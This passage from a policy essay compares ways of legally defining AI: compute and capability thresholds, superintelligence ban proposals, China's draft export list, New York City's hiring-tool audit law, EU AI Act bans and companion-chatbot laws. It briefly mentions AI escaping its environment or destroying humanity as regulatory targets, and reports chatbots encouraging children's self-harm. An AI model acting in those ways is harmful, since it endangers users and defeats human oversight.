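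The list in Annex XIII lets the Commission correct a bad threshold, but it doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria or what score on which benchmark is enough. A developer whose model was trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP can't tell from the list whether the Commission will designate the model. If it is designated, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision.

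Although Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, the power probably doesn't reach the DNA model Evo 2, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

The EU's definition also changes as models improve, so a model can fall outside it while remaining just as dangerous. A compute threshold that follows the frontier has the same problem. Brundage and colleagues similarly define "frontier" systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art.

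### Thresholds in companies' own safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties stronger safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for instance, required safeguards for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline for that help was the tools available in 2021, so a model that met the threshold would still meet it after more capable models were released.

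The definition is very close to the harm, but it is hard to apply. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use proxies such as written plans, harmless laboratory work and exam questions about viruses. Even then, if 5 of 100 novices complete a practice task without the model and 12 of 100 do so with it, someone still has to decide whether the help was "meaningful".

In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. Two months later OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its ChatGPT agent. In practice, both companies applied a rule that covers models that *might* have the capability, a broader group than the written threshold covers.

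Such caution has relatively minor consequences when a company is choosing its own security measures, but under a criminal statute, a developer could be prosecuted because nobody had proved its model harmless. Companies can also reinterpret or rewrite their own thresholds, so vague wording causes fewer problems there than in a law that somebody else enforces.

### The case for defining the danger directly

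Despite these problems, a capability definition follows the danger itself, which no other proxy does. A law about models that can help a novice make a pathogen applies regardless of how much compute or what technique the developer used. It would treat DeepSeek's efficient V3 model the same as an equally able model that cost ten times as much to train, and it wouldn't restrict a large model that only transcribes speech. Better algorithms and new kinds of chips wouldn't make the wording obsolete, as they do with a compute threshold.

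A capability definition also means that a developer can escape the law only by removing the restricted ability, provided that the test detects abilities that are merely hidden. Nvidia escaped the export rule by slowing the links on its A800 chip, but the chip kept most of the restricted function. To escape a law covering models that can help make a pathogen, a developer would have to change its model until it no longer posed that danger.

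That condition is hard to meet in 2026 because tests are still weak. Tests can improve, though, whereas measuring compute more accurately will not make it a better guide to whether a model can design a virus. Capability definitions are therefore most useful where a test is cheap to run, hard to fake and close to the real task. Testing whether a model can break into a copy of a real computer system meets those criteria better than testing whether it can help with biology.

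### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

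A legal definition that required a system to outperform people at essentially everything would cover too little. *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, recounts that by the autumn of 2026 American companies' models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for many years. A model could outperform people in mathematics without meeting the definition. A system that surpassed every human at hacking and biology but was mediocre at running a business would also fall outside it, though it might be exactly what the signatories fear.

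A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This states the feared harm exactly, but nobody could safely test for it, so the draft limits training compute instead. A US Senate bill from September 2025, which would require government testing of advanced models, also covers AI that someone could easily modify to become superintelligent. It doesn't specify how easy the modification has to be, so it would reopen the argument over smartphones.

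Besides limiting compute, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI. These descriptions are easier to test, but the second, read literally, covers distillation and probably a coding assistant that fixes a bug in a training program.

None of these definitions lets a regulator identify a superintelligent system before it exists. A ban could instead cover attempts to build one, since some companies openly say that superintelligence is their goal. The regulator could then act against a company that announced such a project without measuring anything. But the company could stop using the word and continue the same training runs, so the regulator would still need a measurable limit, such as one on compute, to determine whom the ban stops. The capability definition would explain the ban's purpose.

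### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Unlike the proposed bans on superintelligence, the draft gives numbers for many of the abilities it covers. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), took comments until 15 November and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect.

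The outright prohibitions depend partly on data and use. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they cover core technologies of models trained on key national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. An agent is a system that carries out a series of actions by itself. According to 荣, an agent is prohibited only if it also reaches a set level of performance.

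Core technologies of other models and agents need a licence if they meet certain conditions, which 荣 lists:

| Technology | What brings it under the restriction |
|---|---|
| Large models | Any one of: 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Agents that plan | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, 80 per cent accuracy in dividing up the work, 90 per cent success on subtasks |
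| Agents that cooperate | At least 60 working at once, 85 per cent consistency, at most twice a single agent's time |
| Agents that use tools | At least 200 outside tools, 90 per cent accuracy in choosing them, 90 per cent success when combining three or more |
| Fast decision systems | Responses within 200 milliseconds, at least 10 controlled units, better than 90 per cent of people at standard games, and either 20-step decisions or 10 agents at once |

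These percentages depend on the tasks, so they are less precise than they look. An agent might succeed at 95 per cent of subtasks when booking travel and 60 per cent when repairing software. If each subtask independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, an agent will complete a chain of 20 about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). An agent that meets the success figure could therefore fail at the whole job seven times out of eight, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

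A developer could try to avoid other numerical thresholds by limiting an agent to 19 subtasks or 199 tools and letting the buyer remove the limit. As with the autodialler, the question would then be whether the agent still "supports" 200 tools.

Whether a model ranks in the top ten depends on who does the ranking and on what other companies release. A model in tenth place drops off the list, without changing, when a competitor releases a better one. It can still be restricted because of its size, since meeting any one condition is enough.

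The conditions for fast decision systems seem to describe software that controls groups of military drones, but Rong points out that they may also fit programs that play video games. Several Chinese companies have built programs that beat more than 99 per cent of human players at *StarCraft II* or *Honor of Kings*. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but might need a licence to transfer the decision-making technology behind the programs.

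*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the draft also restricts AI-assisted techniques for finding software vulnerabilities. Defenders need the same techniques to find flaws before attackers do, much as penetration testers needed the tools covered by the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software.

Restricting only exports, narrowly defined, avoids much of this potential overreach. The ministry told 谢 and 黄 that installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as exporting technology, but that letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface doesn't. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is also exempt. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten but is exempt because its weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, is still restricted.

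Those exemptions do not fit well with the ministry's stated aim of keeping dangerous technology away from hostile groups, since such a group can download DeepSeek's weights or use a restricted model online. 荣 instead connects the draft to Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, until Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026. The exemptions make more sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology, because that requires restricting transfers of ownership but not ordinary use.

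An ability defined without numbers can cover too much, as an earlier entry on the same list shows. It restricted "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", including speech recognition and the feature that wakes a device when someone speaks to it. In 2022 the ministry proposed limiting that entry to technology for Chinese and minority languages, according to Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022). Most of the new entries have technical indicators, and the ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Exporters would then not need licences for ordinary agents once 20-step plans become routine, but a technique for attacking computers can stay dangerous long after it stops being advanced.

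## Does defining AI by its use work better?

Regulators enforcing a capability law have to find out what a system can do. A law about how people use the system seems to avoid that question. The legal scholars Casey and Lemley recommend this approach in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), advising lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns" whenever possible. They doubt that anyone will find the right definition of robots or AI, because the technology changes quickly and ordinary machines increasingly resemble robots.

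Casey and Lemley warn that California defined a social media "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one. Definitions of machines can also be too narrow. A 2026 bill would have US intelligence agencies assess whether some walking robots are a security risk, but it covers only robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* points out that this leaves out six-legged robots, which could carry the same cameras.

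Some laws do have to distinguish robots from other things. Casey and Lemley would mostly let courts decide case by case what counts as a robot. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want agencies to write one that applies only for a short time.

### The dispute over technology-neutral laws

Their advice resembles an older principle that laws should be "technology-neutral". Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined what the slogan might mean, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, noted that supporters use the term in several senses. It can mean that a law should ban a harmful result however someone causes it, that a law should not favour one technology over its rivals, or that a law's wording should stay applicable as technology changes.

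Neutrally worded rules can be harder to follow. Any company can tell whether it has installed a component that a rule requires. But when a rule requires a result instead, small companies in particular may have to guess which technology will achieve it, according to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015). Some regulations deal with this by giving examples of technologies that qualify.

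The legal scholar Paul Ohm raised a different objection in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). Ohm thinks it is partly good that laws about specific technologies go out of date, because legislators then have to consider a new technology before the government gets power over it. A 1986 American law, for instance, let police record the numbers dialled from a phone on much less evidence than a search warrant requires. In 2001 Congress reworded it to cover "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The same low standard then applied to email and internet addresses, and to later services that Congress never discussed.

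Ohm's argument is strongest for laws that give the government power, because officials have to ask for more power when such a law goes out of date. But an outdated law that protects people leaves them unprotected until the legislature acts, and the companies that benefit from the delay have a strong incentive to prolong it.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City wrote one of the first laws to define AI partly by use. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools*, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

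The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In the city's example, a tool selects 52 per cent of white applicants and 44 per cent of Black applicants, which gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio as long as it publishes the result.

The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, but only if the employer uses the tool's output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to three situations:

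- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The output counts for more than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

An early draft of the rules also covered outputs that "modify" a conclusion. The final version dropped the word, so a tool probably doesn't fall under the law just because its score leads a recruiter to move someone from "yes" to "maybe."

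The second situation is easy to avoid. An employer that gives an AI score 34 per cent of the total mark, and experience and an interview 33 per cent each, needs an audit. It can avoid the audit by counting all three equally, because the AI score then no longer outweighs the others.

A score's official weight also doesn't show how much it affects the result. Suppose the AI score counts for 30 per cent and the other two criteria for 35 per cent each. If applicants' AI scores are spread over 70 points but their other marks over only 10, the AI score can move two applicants' totals apart by up to 21 points, and the other criteria together by only 7. The tool then largely decides who gets the job, even though the rule doesn't cover it.

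### Why 18 audits from 391 employers prove little

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the best-known study of whether employers followed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

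Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The list used to draw the sample also included employers already known to have posted audits, which probably raised the count.

The researchers warn against concluding that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way that the rules don't cover. It might also have hidden the audit deep in its website or ignored the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt. Of 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit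 with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The published results may also be unrepresentative. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, the level that American regulators use as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then withheld them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that an employer has a good reason to withhold a bad audit, since it could help someone sue the employer for discrimination.

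Critics have sometimes overstated the loophole. Under the rules, a token human reviewer doesn't exempt an employer if the score still counts for more than anything else. Yet Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes the view that an employer is exempt if it can claim some human involvement, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says more accurately that the exemption applies when managers play the predominant role. But employers are the first to judge whether they meet that test, and for years hardly anyone checked their judgement.

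### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group.

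According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 of those companies had published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the city reviewed audits badly, but it can't show how many employers wrongly decided that they didn't need one. To find those employers, officials would have to investigate companies that hadn't published audits.

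The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that a tool rejected them.

*Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that the department could but rarely did. The Comptroller is probably right, because the commissioner has general subpoena power, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm also reports that the department has gained money and staff under a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

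There is some evidence that the law changed behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) collected 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months, information that applicants and researchers did not have before.

*Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer gives the result. The same product would then have the same legal status at every company. This would also require audits of scores that recruiters ignore, but an unnecessary audit does much less harm than an unnecessary ban.

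### Emotions and faces in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI by use. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of practices, including AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The text of that ban doesn't limit how the system infers emotions. But the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply that limit to the ban. An employer therefore may not use software that detects anger in a call-centre worker's tone of voice, but the ban doesn't cover software that detects anger in the worker's chat messages. The employer could arguably also transcribe the calls and analyse only the words.

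Whether leaving out text is underreach depends on the reason for the ban, and the Act's preamble gives two. The first is doubt that expressions reliably reveal emotions, since they vary between cultures and situations. The second is that workers and pupils have little power to object, which applies equally to text. Some text analysis is still regulated, because AI that evaluates workers' behaviour generally counts as high-risk, but the duties attached to that category have been postponed until December 2027.

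The rules for police depend on whether they use face recognition live or on recorded footage. Police may not use it live in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need permission in advance from a court or an independent authority. If they search recorded footage, the system is classed as high-risk but legal, and they can ask for permission up to 48 hours after starting. They don't need permission for the first identification of a possible suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime.

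Suppose cameras film a protest one evening. It would normally be illegal for police to match every face as people walk past, but the next morning they could search the same recording for a person suspected of an assault there. The Act counts matching after "limited short delays" as live, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds, but it doesn't define how long a short delay can be.

The distinction between live and recorded footage makes sense if the main danger is that officers will immediately stop the wrong person. It makes less sense if the danger is that people will avoid protests for fear of being identified, because police can use a recording to identify them for as long as someone keeps it. The Act reduces that danger by forbidding later searches that have no link to a crime or a missing person. San Francisco's ban covered searches of both live and recorded footage.

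The amendments that the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026 didn't change these two bans but added another, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies rarely sell general image generators for that purpose, but users can make such images with them. The version that the European Parliament supported in March dealt with this by exempting systems with effective safety measures. A company would have to prevent the harmful use, and couldn't escape the ban just by advertising a harmless one.

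### When is a chatbot a companion?

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was a response to reports that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Despite the word "companion", this is mainly a definition by capability. Use comes in through the exclusions:

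- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity, research or technical help
- video game characters that can discuss only the game, and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses

New York State's law, in force since November 2025, instead covers systems *designed* to simulate a sustained human relationship. To be covered, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

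| Product | California | New York State |
|---|---|---|
| App sold as an AI friend | Covered | Covered if it does all three things |
| General assistant that a user treats as a friend | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| Airline's customer service bot | Excluded if used only for that | Excluded if used only for that |
| Game character that will talk about anything | Probably covered | Depends on whether it asks about emotions |

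Suppose someone uses a general assistant to fix spreadsheets at work and talks to it every night about a divorce. The assistant remembers earlier conversations and replies sympathetically. California's law seems to cover the assistant, because it can evidently meet this user's social needs and isn't used only for productivity. In New York, the company could argue that it designed and marketed the assistant for work, and that the assistant asks about the divorce only when the user brings it up.

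California's wording covers the danger better. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. A law limited to products sold as companions could miss such a case.

The broad definition also covers the assistant when other customers use it only for spreadsheets, because the law classifies products, not conversations. That does little harm, because the duties are fairly light. The company must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexual images and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

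A similar definition would do more damage in a ban. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed another California bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the bots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He warned that the bill might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all.

Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testified for the US Chamber of Commerce that the New York City Council's proposed definitions of "chatbot" and other terms could cover customer service tools and routine business software. Tomkowitz wants the council to regulate clearly defined high-risk uses instead. That would help an airline whose bot only changes bookings, but it wouldn't settle how to treat a general assistant, because its customers decide how to use it.

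### Who decides what a system is for?

New York City lets employers decide for themselves whether a score outweighs other criteria, and the EU gives companies similar discretion. A system on the EU's high-risk list can escape most duties if, for example, it only prepares material for a human decision and doesn't build profiles of people. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, but must document that assessment and enter the system in a public database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but legislators kept it in the 2026 agreement. New York City has no such register. If employers had to file a short statement of why their tools were exempt, the Cornell students could have distinguished employers that claimed an exemption from those that disclosed nothing.

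General models also pose a problem because they have no fixed use. Suppose the owner of a small firm pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot's developer may never have intended it for hiring. Under the EU's rules, someone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the duties of its provider, so the firm's owner might become responsible for technical documentation that only the developer could write. Putting the duties on the developer instead would make the developer responsible for every use a customer might invent.

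Use-based laws can also act too late. Someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer has used it for anything, and the AI Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market. Legislators can sometimes solve this by restricting an earlier act. The AI Act bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, so the ban applies before anyone searches the database. But this works because legislators already knew about Clearview AI, which had built such a database, and they can't list forbidden uses of abilities that nobody has anticipated.

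### Where regulating conduct has worked

O'Shaughnessy notes that laws imposing liability for a harm can sometimes do without a precise definition of AI. Discrimination law already works this way. In 2022 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, because its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled for $365,000 the following year. The law forbids rejecting job applicants for their age by any method, so it didn't matter whether the software was AI.

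Local Law 144 would probably have missed this software. The city's rules cover only techniques in which a computer helps choose the inputs or their weights, and a person presumably set the age limits. The required audits also compare applicants by sex and race, not age.

But the case came to light only after a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few people would think to do that, and a subtler bias might not show up in a single pair of applications. A law that requires audits is meant to find discrimination that applicants can't see, so it has to specify which tools to audit before anyone has proved that they discriminate, which a ban on discriminatory conduct doesn't do.

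The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 was aimed at scalpers whose software buys up concert tickets before fans can, but it defines the offense by conduct. It forbids getting around the controls that ticket sites use to enforce their purchase limits, whether or not a bot does it. Clear wording did not guarantee enforcement, and the Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases only in 2021. In August 2025 it sued a ticket broker that had allegedly evaded the limits with thousands of accounts, many of them fake or bought. Under a ban on "bots", the broker could have defended itself by showing that people had placed the orders.

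## Which drafting methods reduce both kinds of error?

Most of the amendments in the earlier cases kept the central definition and changed other provisions, as San Francisco did with its exception for built-in face recognition. Such changes can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. This tradeoff is hard to see in real laws because nobody has a full list of the products concerned, so it helps to start with an invented law.

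### One sentence, ten products

Suppose criminals are faking people's voices, and a legislature wants to stop anyone from deceiving others this way. Its drafters write one sentence and then revise the verb, the exception and the definition in turn:

1. No one may possess an AI system that can imitate a real person's voice.
2. No one may *use* an AI system *to* imitate a real person's voice.
3. No one may use an AI system to imitate a real person's voice *without that person's consent*.
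4. No one may use *any technology* to make a real person *seem to say something they did not say*, without that person's consent.

The table shows which of ten products each draft covers. It is purely an illustration, and a different ten would give different counts.

| Product | Harmful? | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam call in a cloned voice of the victim's grandson | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
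| Advert with a cloned celebrity praising a fake investment | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cloning kit that a dealer sells to scammers but never uses | Yes | Covered | | | |
| Robocall spliced by hand from a mayor's real speeches | Yes | | | | Covered |
| Phone with a cloning feature that its owner never turned on | No | Covered | | | |
| App that gives a patient back their own lost voice | No | Covered | Covered | | |
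| Audiobook tool that clones a narrator under contract | No | Covered | Covered | | |
| University's fake voices of politicians, for training a detector | No | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Comedian's sketch, spliced by hand from a politician's speeches | No | | | | Covered |
| Satnav with an invented voice | No | | | | |
| **Overreach** | | **4** | **3** | **1** | **2** |
| **Underreach** | | **1** | **2** | **2** | **1** |

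The new verb exempts the phone's owner, but also the dealer. Adding "sell" would cover the dealer again, along with every shop that stocks the phone. The consent exception exempts the patient and the narrator and creates no new errors on this list. The new definition covers the robocall, but also the comedian. Draft 4 is better than draft 1 because it wrongly covers half as many cases and wrongly misses no more. Whether it is better than draft 3 depends on whether a legislature thinks it is worse to let a voter be misled or to silence a comedian.

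Adding "in order to deceive" would exempt the university and the comedian, and a ban on supplying tools to known scammers would cover the dealer. The law would then classify all ten products correctly. This is weak evidence that it would classify other products correctly, because anyone can write a definition that fits products they have already thought of. Both additions also depend on what somebody intended or knew, which an inspector can't learn from the product.

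### Tests of purpose and use

Rules about purpose, end users and end uses can reduce both kinds of error because they treat the same product differently depending on who uses it and why. The American licence exception for security tools, for example, distinguishes testers who have the computer owner's permission from spies who don't. But someone has to find out the purpose, and people can lie about it. A buyer can order through a front company, and the maker of a companion chatbot can describe it as an office assistant.

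JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) objects that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty for developers and discourage innovation. That is a good argument against using such a test to decide whether a company may train a model. It is a weaker argument against using one in the voice law, because a scammer knows the purpose of the call.

An exception for built-in functions that nobody uses is easier to check, since the buyer can see whether the manufacturer installed the function and whether anyone can delete it. But it is useful only where a law bans possession or purchase. It also creates a small gap, because someone could later turn the function on secretly.

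### Covering broadly, then releasing

American export rules contain an unusually elaborate version of this idea. They control military aircraft and other weapons, and parts "specially designed" for them. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2013), the earlier definition had covered simple parts, parts with many uses and parts that no longer had any military value.

Companies also disagreed about what "specially designed" meant. Many thought any slight change to a part's shape was enough, while others thought the part had to have no other use. Two of them cited the minutes of a 1975 meeting of the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013).

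The definition that took effect in October 2013 works by "catch and release". It first covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a controlled item. It then releases whatever meets one of several conditions. The State Department's version, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, is nearly the same as the Commerce Department's. In outline, it releases a part if:

- the government has already ruled that it belongs under the Commerce Department's looser rules
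- it is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar item, whatever its shape
- it does the same job as a part in an ordinary product that is already in production, and differs at most in ways needed to make it fit
- its developers meant it for both military and ordinary products, or had no particular product in mind, and have documents from the time to prove it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft. The pump is released from control if a manufacturer reshapes it only to fit inside a military aircraft, but it stays controlled if the manufacturer also changes how it performs.

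The condition about ordinary products needs no amendment to stay current. Once a part is in production for a pick-up truck, the government no longer controls the same part in a military vehicle. A fixed speed limit for computers did not release them as they became common. The risk is that a part can stay useful to an enemy after it becomes common, but controlling something that any truck owner can buy achieves little anyway.

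The definition deliberately errs towards covering too much. The bureau wrote that overreach in the first step "can be tolerated to some degree", and it released only parts that never warrant control. It also acknowledged that the new wording might increase the number of controlled items. Exporters also have more work, since they may need to apply the test three times under different lists. The law firm Steptoe says part of the definition is still "highly vague", though it finds the rule for parts and components clearer.

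The European Commission similarly treats large AI models as general-purpose but exempts one that only transcribes speech. More exemptions could spare other narrow models. But developers could also design models to qualify for each new exemption, which is probably why the export rules require documents from the time of development.

### Joining two tests with "and" or "or"

A law can also combine proxies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations *or* if it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million.

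The "or" allowed the bill to cover small models that matched large ones through better algorithms, while the "and" excluded ordinary developers whom cheaper computing would have brought over the threshold.

Suppose again that 40 of 1,000 tools are harmful, and that lawmakers have two tests. Each test flags 90 per cent of the harmful tools and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, independently of the other.

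| Rule | Harmless tools covered | Harmful tools missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 96 | 4 |
| Both tests ("and") | About 10 | About 8 |
| Either test ("or") | About 182 | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring a tool to meet both tests exempts about 86 harmless tools and misses about 4 more harmful ones. Most changes to a single threshold could not do as well, but this result depends on the tests being independent, and compute and cost are closely related. LawAI notes that any model above 10²⁶ operations would have cost more than $100 million at the time, so the cost test would at first have exempted none of them.

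### Regulating the company

Revenue is less closely tied to compute. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups that such a test would exempt, argues for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. It points out that small teams sometimes build costly models, so training cost doesn't reliably separate small developers from large ones.

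LawAI (2025) suggested that California judge each part of a definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is and how easily it adapts. Revenue is clear, but it tracks safety risk poorly, because a revenue test exempts a company with no sales however powerful its model is. For example, Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had anything to sell.

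Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base the whole law on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute is getting harder to count. Regulators have to decide whether to include failed runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

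They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company might own a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Someone who combined them could do more harm than with either alone, yet a law about powerful models might not cover the weaker one.

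American law has regulators approve each drug but supervise banks as institutions. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a bank's mistakes can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their models and have to keep defending them against new attacks.

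Supervising the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, whether they came from a new model, an adjusted one or better software around an old one. The group of companies at the frontier changes less often than their models do, so legislators could more easily keep the definition up to date.

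Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of use-based laws. They discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that posting a job advert on social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. Their example is a small business, which the bill seems to have exempted, but a large employer would have had the same problem. In their handbook for drafters, *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) likewise point out that other terms, such as "developer" and "consequential decision", often affect whom a law covers more than its definition of AI does.

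One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for instance by using banking law's tests for common control. So few companies spend this much that an artificial split would be obvious. This reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but perhaps less so for a developer that buys its research from a company it doesn't control.

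Small developers with dangerous models are a more serious problem. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's main training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, but a company could evidently build a strong model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because their systems would pose new dangers first.

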